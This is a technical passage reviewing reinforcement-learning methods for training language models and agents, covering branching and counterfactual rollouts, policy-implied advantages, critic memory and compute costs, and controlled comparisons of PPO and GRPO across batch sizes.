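Branching an agent's rollout requires a snapshot of the environment, because feeding back the text record of the agent's actions does not restore the files the agent edited or the programs it started.

*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves snapshots at the steps where the policy is least certain. The agent completes one trajectory, then returns to those steps, samples other actions and follows each to the end. The advantage of an action is its final reward minus the average reward of its siblings. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

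| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58.2 | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| GRPO | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 |
| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| Branching Policy Optimization | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 |

The description of the matched budget is inconsistent, because GRPO gets 8 trajectories per task and the branching method gets up to 13. An ablation on WebShop is a clearer comparison, since both versions used about 13 trajectories. The success rate was 62.4% without branching and 67.8% with it. The VinePPO baseline was weak because it had only eight value rollouts for eight trajectories, while the original VinePPO used nine rollouts per step.

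The proof that the advantages are unbiased covers only the actions at the branches. Earlier steps receive a discounted copy of each branch's advantage. Because all siblings share those steps, the copies average to zero whether an earlier action was good or bad. Removing these copies still lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which the theory does not explain.

A snapshot took 0.04 seconds in WebShop and 1.9 seconds in the software tasks, where a trajectory lasted about three minutes. Snapshots therefore added at most 4.2% to the time.

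For software repair, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, restore up to four decision points per trajectory and try one different action at each. The original action's advantage is its final reward minus the reward of the alternative. If the alternatives follow the policy's own probabilities, the expected result is

$$\frac{A^\pi(s,a)}{1-\pi(a \mid s)}$$

because the original action is excluded from the comparison. The sign is correct, but likely actions get more weight. Suppose the policy picks action A 90% of the time with a 60% chance of success, and otherwise picks B with a 20% chance. The true advantage of A is 0.04, while the comparison with B gives 0.4. The method skips steps where the policy is nearly certain, which limits this distortion.

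With branching, a 14-billion-parameter model achieved a 41.7% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO on the same number of training trajectories. Branching increased compute from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, but extra compute alone does not explain the gain, because GRPO reached only 36.7% when trained for the same wall-clock time. Runs with three random seeds support the result.

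Li and colleagues made restarts reliable by keeping only tasks that behaved consistently when rerun, which left 3,472. Many useful agent tasks would fail this filter. An agent that sends an email, buys a ticket or changes a shared database cannot undo the action by restoring its own container, and a second branch might repeat it. Live websites also change between branches, so a difference in reward may come from the site rather than the action. A simulated copy of the service avoids the side effects, but the values are then measured for the simulation rather than the real service.

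Comparing finished trajectories avoids restarts. *ReflectPO* (2026) merges ordinary trajectories with identical histories into a tree and credits an action with the child node's average reward minus the parent's. *LEAF* (2026) similarly groups sampled responses from speech-aware language models by exact shared prefixes. Long written responses tend to diverge within a few words, so exact matching gives little information about later steps. *SCAD* (2026) therefore groups an agent's subtasks by similarity of meaning, which finds more matches but may treat different situations as the same.

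### VIMPO: values implied by the policy

VIMPO needs neither a critic nor continuations from intermediate prefixes. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, derive token-level advantages from the policy's own probabilities. They start from a policy $\pi^*$ that maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model at each step. Such a policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}\, \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

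where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the average over tokens removes $Z(s)$ and leaves the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \beta\,\text{KL}(s)$$

If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the optimal policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.19 and the advantages are 0.28β and −1.11β.

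VIMPO applies this formula to the policy in training. The advantages along a response should add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt, which the average reward $\bar R$ of eight responses estimates. The value loss penalises any difference:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t - \left(R - \bar R\right)\right]^2, \qquad \hat A_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\text{KL}_t$$

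Training treats the KL term as a constant. A second loss uses the individual $\hat A_t$, after normalisation, as the advantages in PPO.

The formula is exact only at the optimum, and training starts far from it. When the policy still equals the reference, every $\hat A_t$ is zero, and the gradient of the value loss is

$$-\beta\left(R - \bar R\right)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

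This is the group-baseline update, which gives every token equal credit. Credit differs between tokens only after earlier updates have changed some probabilities more than others. The PPO loss then favors tokens that have already become more likely than under the reference, whether because they improved the reasoning or only because they changed the format.

The small β makes the optimum hard to approach. The main experiments use β = 0.0005, so at the optimum, the log-ratios for a success with $R - \bar R = 0.5$ must exceed the KL terms by 1,000 in total, or an average of 1 per token in a 1,000-token response. A token that the policy is almost sure to write contributes almost nothing, because its log-ratio nearly equals the KL term. The policy became very confident early in training, so the loss probably never came close to zero on most responses.

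Even a loss of zero in VIMPO would determine only the sum of the advantages in a response. Many ways of dividing credit among its tokens give the same sum, and only other responses that share a prefix with it can show which is right. Long prefixes rarely recur, so VIMPO has the same shortage of evidence as a critic.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO averaged 39.5% across four mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 37.4%. With a quarter of the training rewards flipped at random, VIMPO averaged 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO 32.2%. Kang and colleagues ran each method once and did not compare VIMPO with PPO. Their GRPO baseline also had no KL penalty, so VIMPO's link to the reference model may explain part of the difference, particularly under noisy rewards. Removing the PPO loss slowed learning, which shows that the implied advantages help optimisation. It does not show that they identify the right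 steps, which could be tested directly by comparing them with Monte Carlo advantages at the same prefixes.

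## Memory and compute cost of a critic and ways to reduce it

Unlike Monte Carlo rollouts, an ordinary critic requires no extra text generation, but it is a second large network to store and train.

### What a critic adds to memory

Training usually combines the Adam optimiser with mixed precision, in which most calculations use 16-bit numbers while the optimiser keeps 32-bit ones. The table shows what this requires for a critic with seven billion parameters.

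| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Seven-billion-parameter critic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

A frozen 7-billion-parameter model needs only its 16-bit weights, which take 14 GB. If an automatic check supplies the reward and there is no reference model, adding a critic as large as the policy doubles total memory from 112 to 224 GB. In preference-based training with a frozen reward model and reference model of the same size, the critic raises the total by 80%, from 140 to 252 GB. Spreading the critic over eight GPUs puts 14 GB on each but leaves the total unchanged.

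The critic also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. This memory grows with the number of tokens in each training step, so long responses require a lot of it. Software can discard most activations and recompute them later, which adds roughly one forward pass of compute.

### Why time rises less than memory

If each network has $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, and a backward pass takes about $4N$.

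| Work per response token | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the response | $2N$ | none |
| Computing probabilities or values | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| One training pass | $6N$ | $6N$ |
| Total | $10N$ | $8N$ |

The critic adds 80% to the arithmetic but much less to the time. Generation takes a long time relative to its arithmetic because the policy produces tokens one after another, while scoring and training process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Besta and colleagues conclude that the critic doubles training compute, but that generation dominates the total time. For example, if a step takes 100 seconds without a critic and 70 of those are generation, the critic repeats the work of the other 30 seconds, so the step takes 130 seconds.

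Measured overheads are close to this example. Shen and colleagues report that each policy update took 27% to 40% longer than with a GRPO variant. Their critic made two training passes over each batch, while the policy made one. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SAPO* that the critic took about a quarter of each PPO iteration on simulated household tasks, so each iteration took about a third longer than it would have without the critic.

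A critic can slow training further if it leaves too little memory for efficient batches. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the critic, as ReMax does, halved memory use and doubled training throughput compared with PPO. Larger batches may explain part of that speed-up.

The critic also takes engineering effort. It needs its own learning rate, warm-up and checkpoints, and engineers must decide which GPUs it runs on. If it shares GPUs with the policy, the two must take turns. If it has its own GPUs, they may sit idle while the policy generates text.

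### What a group baseline costs instead

Because a group baseline needs several responses to each prompt, a batch with a fixed number of responses $B$ covers fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show how this affects the variance of the policy gradient when each prompt gets $m$ responses:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

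Here $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between prompts. If $\Sigma_w$ is four times $\Sigma_b$, raising $m$ from 1 to 8 multiplies the variance by 2.4. Choi and colleagues tested this with the same fixed baseline for both settings and found that eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one, especially when the prompts came from several domains.

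In asynchronous training, grouping responses also causes waiting, because an update can't use a group until its slowest response finishes (Ruan et al.). If 10% of responses are very slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one. In synchronous training, the whole batch already waits for its slowest response, so grouping adds little delay.

Groups whose responses all succeed or all fail are wasted. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, this happens to 66% of groups of eight. A critic can reduce this waste by predicting a prompt's difficulty before the policy answers it. Shen and colleagues combine that prediction with the prompt's past results to estimate a success rate $\hat p$, then accept the prompt with probability

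$$a = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

where $a_{\min}$ gives every prompt some chance of selection. Prompts near a 50% success rate are the most likely to enter training. On a 35-billion-parameter model, this reduced the number of discarded responses and raised the best average score from 79.04 to 80.49 with groups of eight. With one response per prompt, it rose from 74.40 to 76.94.

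A critic avoids the overhead of sampling groups of responses only if training uses one response per prompt. VAPO samples 16 responses per prompt and AsyPPO, described next, samples 32, so both have the overhead of groups and a critic.

### AsyPPO: two small critics

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) introduces AsyPPO, which replaces the full-size critic with two small ones. In preliminary tests on mathematics with checked answers, a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could train an eight-billion-parameter policy, though less well than a full-size critic. Averaging the predictions of two such critics helped little at first, because both had started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same responses, so their predictions were nearly identical.

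If each critic's error has variance $s^2$ and the two errors have correlation $r$, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{s^2(1+r)}{2}$$

Averaging two critics' estimates halves the error variance when their errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it when the errors are identical. AsyPPO therefore trains the critics on different data. It splits the 32 responses to each prompt evenly between the two critics, so both see every prompt, although Liu and colleagues describe the data as disjoint sets of prompts.

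The average prediction supplies the advantages, with λ = 1 in the published settings. The difference between the two predictions also changes the policy's loss in two ways:

- AsyPPO drops the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most from the policy update. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy has little left to learn there.
- It excludes the 20% on which they disagree most from the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. They argue that such tokens often have little to do with the reasoning.

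Agreement between two critics is an imperfect sign that their value estimates for a prefix are accurate, because critics with the same bias also agree. The published algorithm also updates the critics on a batch before computing that batch's advantages, which lets a response's reward leak into its own baseline. Taking each response's baseline from the critic that did not train on it would prevent this.

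The table compares AsyPPO with PPO using a full-size critic.

| Model and task | Before training | PPO | AsyPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 41.4 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 4.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding | 45.6 | 49.7 | 55.2 |

On a 14-billion-parameter policy, AsyPPO with two 4-billion-parameter critics scored about 3 points higher than GRPO. In separate tests, dropping the tokens on which the critics agreed most added about 6 points, and filtering the entropy bonus added about 7 compared with an ordinary bonus. Either change could account for AsyPPO's lead over PPO, so the results do not show that small critics predict values better than large ones.

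AsyPPO reduced peak memory by about 20% compared with PPO, to around GRPO's level. By the arithmetic above, two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each need 54 GB together for weights and training state, while one with 14 billion needs 224 GB. Total memory fell by a smaller share than critic memory because the policy, activations and generation still take up space.

The time saving was about 20 seconds in a step of roughly 800 seconds, or 2.5%. This figure understates the hardware a critic uses, because Liu and colleagues gave the critics as many GPUs as the policy. Smaller critics could save more if they also ran on fewer GPUs.

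### Sharing the policy's network

A critic can also reuse the policy's hidden states, so that only a small value head has to be added. However, the value loss may damage the policy, which is why Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy needs features for choosing actions, while the critic needs features for predicting returns. If the value loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

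One solution is to stop the value head's gradient before it reaches the shared network. *ADAPT* (2026) does this for a navigation model that uses sound and depth images, and *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does it for language-model agents. *TRIAGE* (2026) includes a similar baseline whose value head has only a few thousand trainable parameters. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that a shared network worked about as well as separate networks if it was frozen during critic updates, but that training collapsed otherwise. That experiment used simulated control tasks and bootstrapped targets, so language models may behave differently. A drawback of stopping the gradient is that the critic can use only the features the policy provides.

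SAPO lets the value loss update the whole network but limits that loss's influence. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the policy can never generate, and computes the value as the difference between their scores, multiplied by the maximum reward. It computes this value before each of the agent's turns and uses it in turn-level GAE.

It computes the same difference again after the turn to estimate the return given that action. This second estimate is not used to compute the advantages, but learning it gives the shared value readout more training. One forward pass therefore produces the policy's probabilities and both estimates.

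The simulated tasks gave rewards of up to 10. SAPO divides the value targets by 10, so the two scores need to differ by at most about 1 instead of 10. Early errors, and the gradients they produce in the shared network, are also about a tenth as large. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model | ALFWorld, PPO | ALFWorld, SAPO | ALFWorld, SAPO without scaled targets | WebShop, PPO | WebShop, SAPO |
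|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.0 | 94.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 | 96.1 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.9 | 98.7 | not reported | 84.8 | 84.4 |

SAPO matched PPO with a separate critic, which also used turn-level GAE. The large drop without scaling may come from value gradients disturbing the policy. But scaling also makes the values easier to learn, and Liang and colleagues did not test a version that stops the gradient, so the cause is uncertain.

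Peak memory was 15.2% to 35.6% lower than PPO's, and iterations took 22.6% to 23.6% less time. The largest memory saving was on WebShop with the smallest model, where peak memory fell from 139.1 to 89.6 GB. The weights and training state of a 1.5-billion-parameter critic account for only about 24 GB of the 49.5 GB saved, and the critic's activations probably account for much of the rest.

### Adapter-based critics

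Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between separate and shared networks. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, giving $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters, 0.8% as many as $W$. Only these parameters need gradients and optimiser state.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient RLHF*, using preference-based training with a learned reward model. Their LoRA-PPO still loads four copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Hydra-PPO loads one, with separate adapters for the policy and the critic. Switching the adapters off recovers the reference model and the reward model. J-Hydra-PPO uses a single adapter for both policy and critic. The last column is the average win rate against the other methods, judged by GPT-4.

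| Method | Batch size | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% |
| J-Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% |

Hydra-PPO uses the memory it saves for a larger batch, which cuts the time per response by 65%. It had a higher win rate than LoRA-PPO, but this may be because it used a different starting model and reward model. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, LoRA-PPO had the higher win rate.

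Comparing Hydra-PPO with J-Hydra-PPO is more informative because both start from the same model. Hydra-PPO, which gives the critic a separate adapter, used only 1.6 GB more memory than J-Hydra-PPO and had a win rate 9 points higher. J-Hydra-PPO finished below the model it started from. This supports keeping value updates separate from policy updates, although the experiment did not test long reasoning with checked answers.

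### How small can a critic be?

How small a critic can be depends partly on the size of the policy. Liu and colleagues found that a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could train an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter critic worked for the larger policy, and so did AsyPPO's two 1.7-billion-parameter critics. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, making AsyPPO's critics larger steadily raised the best MATH-500 score, but using more than two critics brought no comparable gain.

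In GenAC's experiment, by contrast, larger scalar critics did not predict values more accurately. Liu and colleagues measured the policy's accuracy rather than the critic's error, and they acknowledge that more random seeds are needed. The size threshold they report may therefore reflect how reliably a critic trains as much as what it can represent.

Predicting a prompt's difficulty takes far less capacity. SPPO uses a critic about a fifth of the policy's size, and POISE (Choi et al.) uses a linear probe with about 5,000 weights for a four-billion-parameter policy. The probe's inputs are the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about the tokens it wrote, all of which training already computes.

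POISE samples two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the other, so that each baseline is independent of the response being scored. On mathematics with checked answers, this gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a token-level critic as large as the policy. Predicting each baseline from the response being scored lowered accuracy to 40.7%. A version that sampled one response per prompt and predicted the baseline from the prompt alone reached 47.5%.

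POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, so its success is not evidence that a probe could estimate the value of partial responses. Choi and colleagues leave token-level values to future work.

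## Critics compared with group baselines under matched conditions

A critic is worth training only if it produces a better policy than a group baseline would with the same resources. A fair test has to use the same policy objective, number of trajectories, tuning effort and compute for both. Researchers can keep the objective fixed because how a method computes advantages is separate from how it updates the policy. For instance, Lambert points out that RLOO's advantages would also work with PPO's clipping.

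Most published comparisons leave at least one of these conditions unmatched. SAO's clipping rule explains most of its lead over ordinary GRPO, and VAPO uses a loss that DAPO lacks. BPCO and Dr. GRPO trained on equal numbers of responses, but BPCO also needs compute for its critic. Tuning is harder to equalise, because PPO has settings that GRPO doesn't, and researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully. Nearly all of these comparisons also use a single batch size, although the ranking of methods can change with batch size.

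### A comparison across batch sizes

A November 2026 study by Wei and colleagues addresses several of these problems with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO maximised the same objective, which excludes any token whose probability has fallen below half or risen above five times its value at generation. At each batch size, both methods trained on the same number of trajectories, with one per prompt for PPO and up to 16 for GRPO. PPO's λ followed the length-adaptive formula with α = 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a smaller α means more bootstrapping.

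| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest trajectory | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens over 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All rewards were automatic and came at the end of each trajectory. Wei and colleagues counted one method as ahead of another only if the gap in mean scores exceeded twice its standard error.

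### Alignment and noise

They explain the results in terms of the direction of the policy gradient, because optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. Two numbers describe each method. A method's alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, so 1 means that they point the same way. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one trajectory, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

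Averaging over a batch of $B$ trajectories divides the variance by $B$. If the average gradient has length $m$, the batch gradient has an expected squared length of $m^2(1+\nu/B)$, while its component along the true gradient still averages $cm$. Dividing that component by the typical length gives the expected agreement with the true gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

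A larger batch reduces the noise term but cannot raise the agreement above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, which helps with small batches and hurts with large ones. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$, because including a response in its own group average reduces the magnitude of the expected gradient without changing its direction.

For example, suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$, heavily bootstrapped PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 500$, and lightly bootstrapped PPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. The table gives the expected agreement.

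| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 512 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2,048 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 8,192 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 32,768 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Setting two of these expressions equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO. If $q$ is the square of GRPO's alignment divided by the square of PPO's, and $\nu_G$ and $\nu_P$ are their noise scales, then

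$$B^* = \frac{\nu_G - q\,\nu_P}{q - 1}$$

For heavy bootstrapping, $q$ is 1/0.64 = 1.5625, so the crossover batch size is (2,000 − 1.5625 × 500) / 0.5625, or about 2,170. For light bootstrapping, it is about 8,260. Doubling both noise scales doubles it.

Longer tasks can raise the noise scale. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy gradient without a baseline is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of actions and $C$ is an upper bound on the expected squared norm of each action's log-probability gradient. The bound grows with $H$ because these gradients are uncorrelated, which makes their expected squared norms add. Since $CH$ is only an upper bound, the actual noise may not grow with length.

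Wei and colleagues tested this account in two control tasks, HalfCheetah and Pendulum. In Pendulum, the policy has to swing up a pole and balance it. The formula's median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As tasks grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO, which uses a critic, always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had less noise in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the formula favors GRPO at every batch size because PPO's lower alignment came with no reduction in noise.

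### Which method led

The next table shows how the two methods compared on the control tasks as batch size grew. "Level" means that PPO had lost its lead by that batch size and that the methods tied at the largest batch size.

| Task | Actions | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
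| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

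GRPO generally took longer to catch up with PPO on longer tasks, and it also took longer on the harder task. The exception was the longest version of HalfCheetah, where heavily bootstrapped PPO lost its lead early.

The language models followed a similar pattern. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
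|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
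| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With light bootstrapping, PPO lost its lead over GRPO at large batches but did not fall behind. With α = 0.1, however, it trailed GRPO by 2.0 points at a batch size of 1,024. SAO uses batches of 128 agent trajectories with α = 1.5, which is in the range where the critic helped most.

Comparing methods at equal batch sizes leaves out the responses used to pretrain the critic. In mathematics, pretraining used 3,200 responses, as many as an entire training run at a batch size of 4. With those included, PPO with α = 0.5 needed 6,400 responses to reach 43.0, while GRPO at a batch size of 16 needed 12,800 to reach 43.3. The critic therefore still saved data, though less than the table indicates.

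### What the critic cost in compute

At small budgets, the critic saved more compute than it used. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 scored 33.8 in an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed a batch of 512 and an estimated 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. These estimates exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this one run brings PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also exclude processor time for the sandboxes where the agents ran commands, which would have added more to the run with the larger batch.

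At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO's best average came at a batch size of 1,024 and took less compute than any run with a larger batch. When there are enough samples for the two methods to tie, training the critic mostly just adds compute. That could change if trajectories take more compute to generate, because generation already accounts for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time on the terminal tasks.

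The terminal results are less certain than the mathematics results because each comes from a single training seed. Their standard errors reflect repeated evaluation of the same trained policy, not variation between training runs. Wei and colleagues also used one starting model per setting and did not vary the size of the critic. They tried a few critic settings but kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for every batch size, and tuning that rate might move the crossovers.

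The critics also had privileged input: reference answers and solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. This input seems to have mattered little in mathematics. With α = 1.5, removing it changed the benchmark average by at most 0.3 points, even though explained variance at the last token fell from 0.97 to 0.53. Wei and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on terminal tasks, where the grading tests may be much more informative to the critic.

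### Early comparisons on reasoning tasks

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops PPO's critic to save memory and compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two methods directly by training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the MATH problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of λ = 0.95 but came close at λ = 1, so the gap at the default setting was largely due to the choice of λ rather than the critic.

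DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needed this extra tuning and a second large network. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that long reasoning makes values hard to predict, since a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Such revisions do make outcomes harder to predict, but the value of a prefix is still meaningful because it already averages over later corrections.

Hu and colleagues trained Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, using PPO with λ = 1, and it became the main early counterexample. The table compares it with DeepSeek's published GRPO model, which started from the same base model.

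| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B (GRPO) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (PPO) | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

The lead on AIME is about a third of one problem. Hu and colleagues used their own dataset of about 129,000 problems, finished with 100 steps on the hardest ones, and did not train a GRPO model on the same data. Their result shows that a critic can work at this scale, but not that the critic caused the small lead. The alignment account would also predict nearly equal scores for a batch of 8,192 responses. Their critic took 12 optimisation steps for each policy step, which may have helped it keep up with the policy. In their tests of λ, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated when λ was 0.95, as in DeepSeek's experiment.

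Other reports from the same months found mixed results with λ = 1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes Logic-RL, a project in which PPO with λ = 1 clearly outperformed GRPO on logic puzzles, but cautions that this may not carry over to mathematics or coding. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO became unstable even with λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping, when trained on four olympiad problems that the policy never solved. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, and the returns grew exponentially from about step 100. A group baseline would have given every response an advantage of zero and left the policy unchanged.

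### Single responses without a critic

SAO's results suggested that training on one response per prompt needs a critic, because replacing the critic with a running average of each prompt's past rewards removed most of the gains. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a different team from the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, challenge this. Their baseline is the average reward of the whole current batch, in which every response answers a different prompt:

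$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j$$

This average comes from recent responses, so it lags much less than SAO's running average. But it doesn't adjust for differences in difficulty between prompts, and it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

Two other changes keep training stable. The first is to average the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so that long failures don't outweigh short successes. When the team instead averaged over all tokens in the batch, the share of responses cut off at the length limit reached 45.3% after about 150 updates, compared with 17.2% for the original loss. The second is to discard a whole response if the policy's probabilities for its tokens have changed too much, on average, since the policy generated it.

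The most controlled test compared two training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One used 128 prompts with one response each and a batch-average baseline, while the other used 32 prompts with four responses each and a group baseline, with everything else the same. The batch-average run was ahead by 0.43 points over 30 evaluations on AIME, but behind by 0.22 over the last seven. Successive checkpoints of either run typically differed by 0.8 points, so the two baselines were about equally good.

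The choice of problems favored the batch average. The starting model solved each of the 1,460 training problems 20% to 80% of the time. If success rates are spread evenly over that range, differences between prompts account for only 12% of the variance in reward, which is the most that a perfect prediction of each prompt's difficulty could remove. If half the prompts had a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%, such a prediction could remove 64%. A critic would probably beat the batch average by more on a less carefully filtered dataset.

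FlashREINFORCE also outscored GRPO by 6.7 and 6.8 points when training two models to use a Python tool. Those GRPO runs lacked the new loss, and the controlled test suggests that a group baseline can do just as well with that loss. FlashREINFORCE stayed stable for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model, with responses from policies about eight updates old.

None of these experiments included a trained critic. Hu and colleagues report success rates on ALFWorld of 98.3% in familiar scenes and 96.5% in new ones with a seven-billion-parameter model. PPO and SAPO, which both use critics, reached about 96% with a model of the same size, but in separate experiments with different training and evaluation procedures. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task. Ruan and colleagues' SPO++ also trains on single responses without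 a critic, but their experiments compare it only with its predecessor. The two methods show that single-response training can work without a critic, but it is still untested whether a critic would improve on them.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

In an earlier study of preference-based training, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with simpler methods on summarisation and on the helpful and harmless (HH) dialogue dataset. They used models of about seven billion parameters and a learned reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference response.

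| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | HH dialogue, Pythia | HH dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1, no clipping | Critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Other responses to the prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

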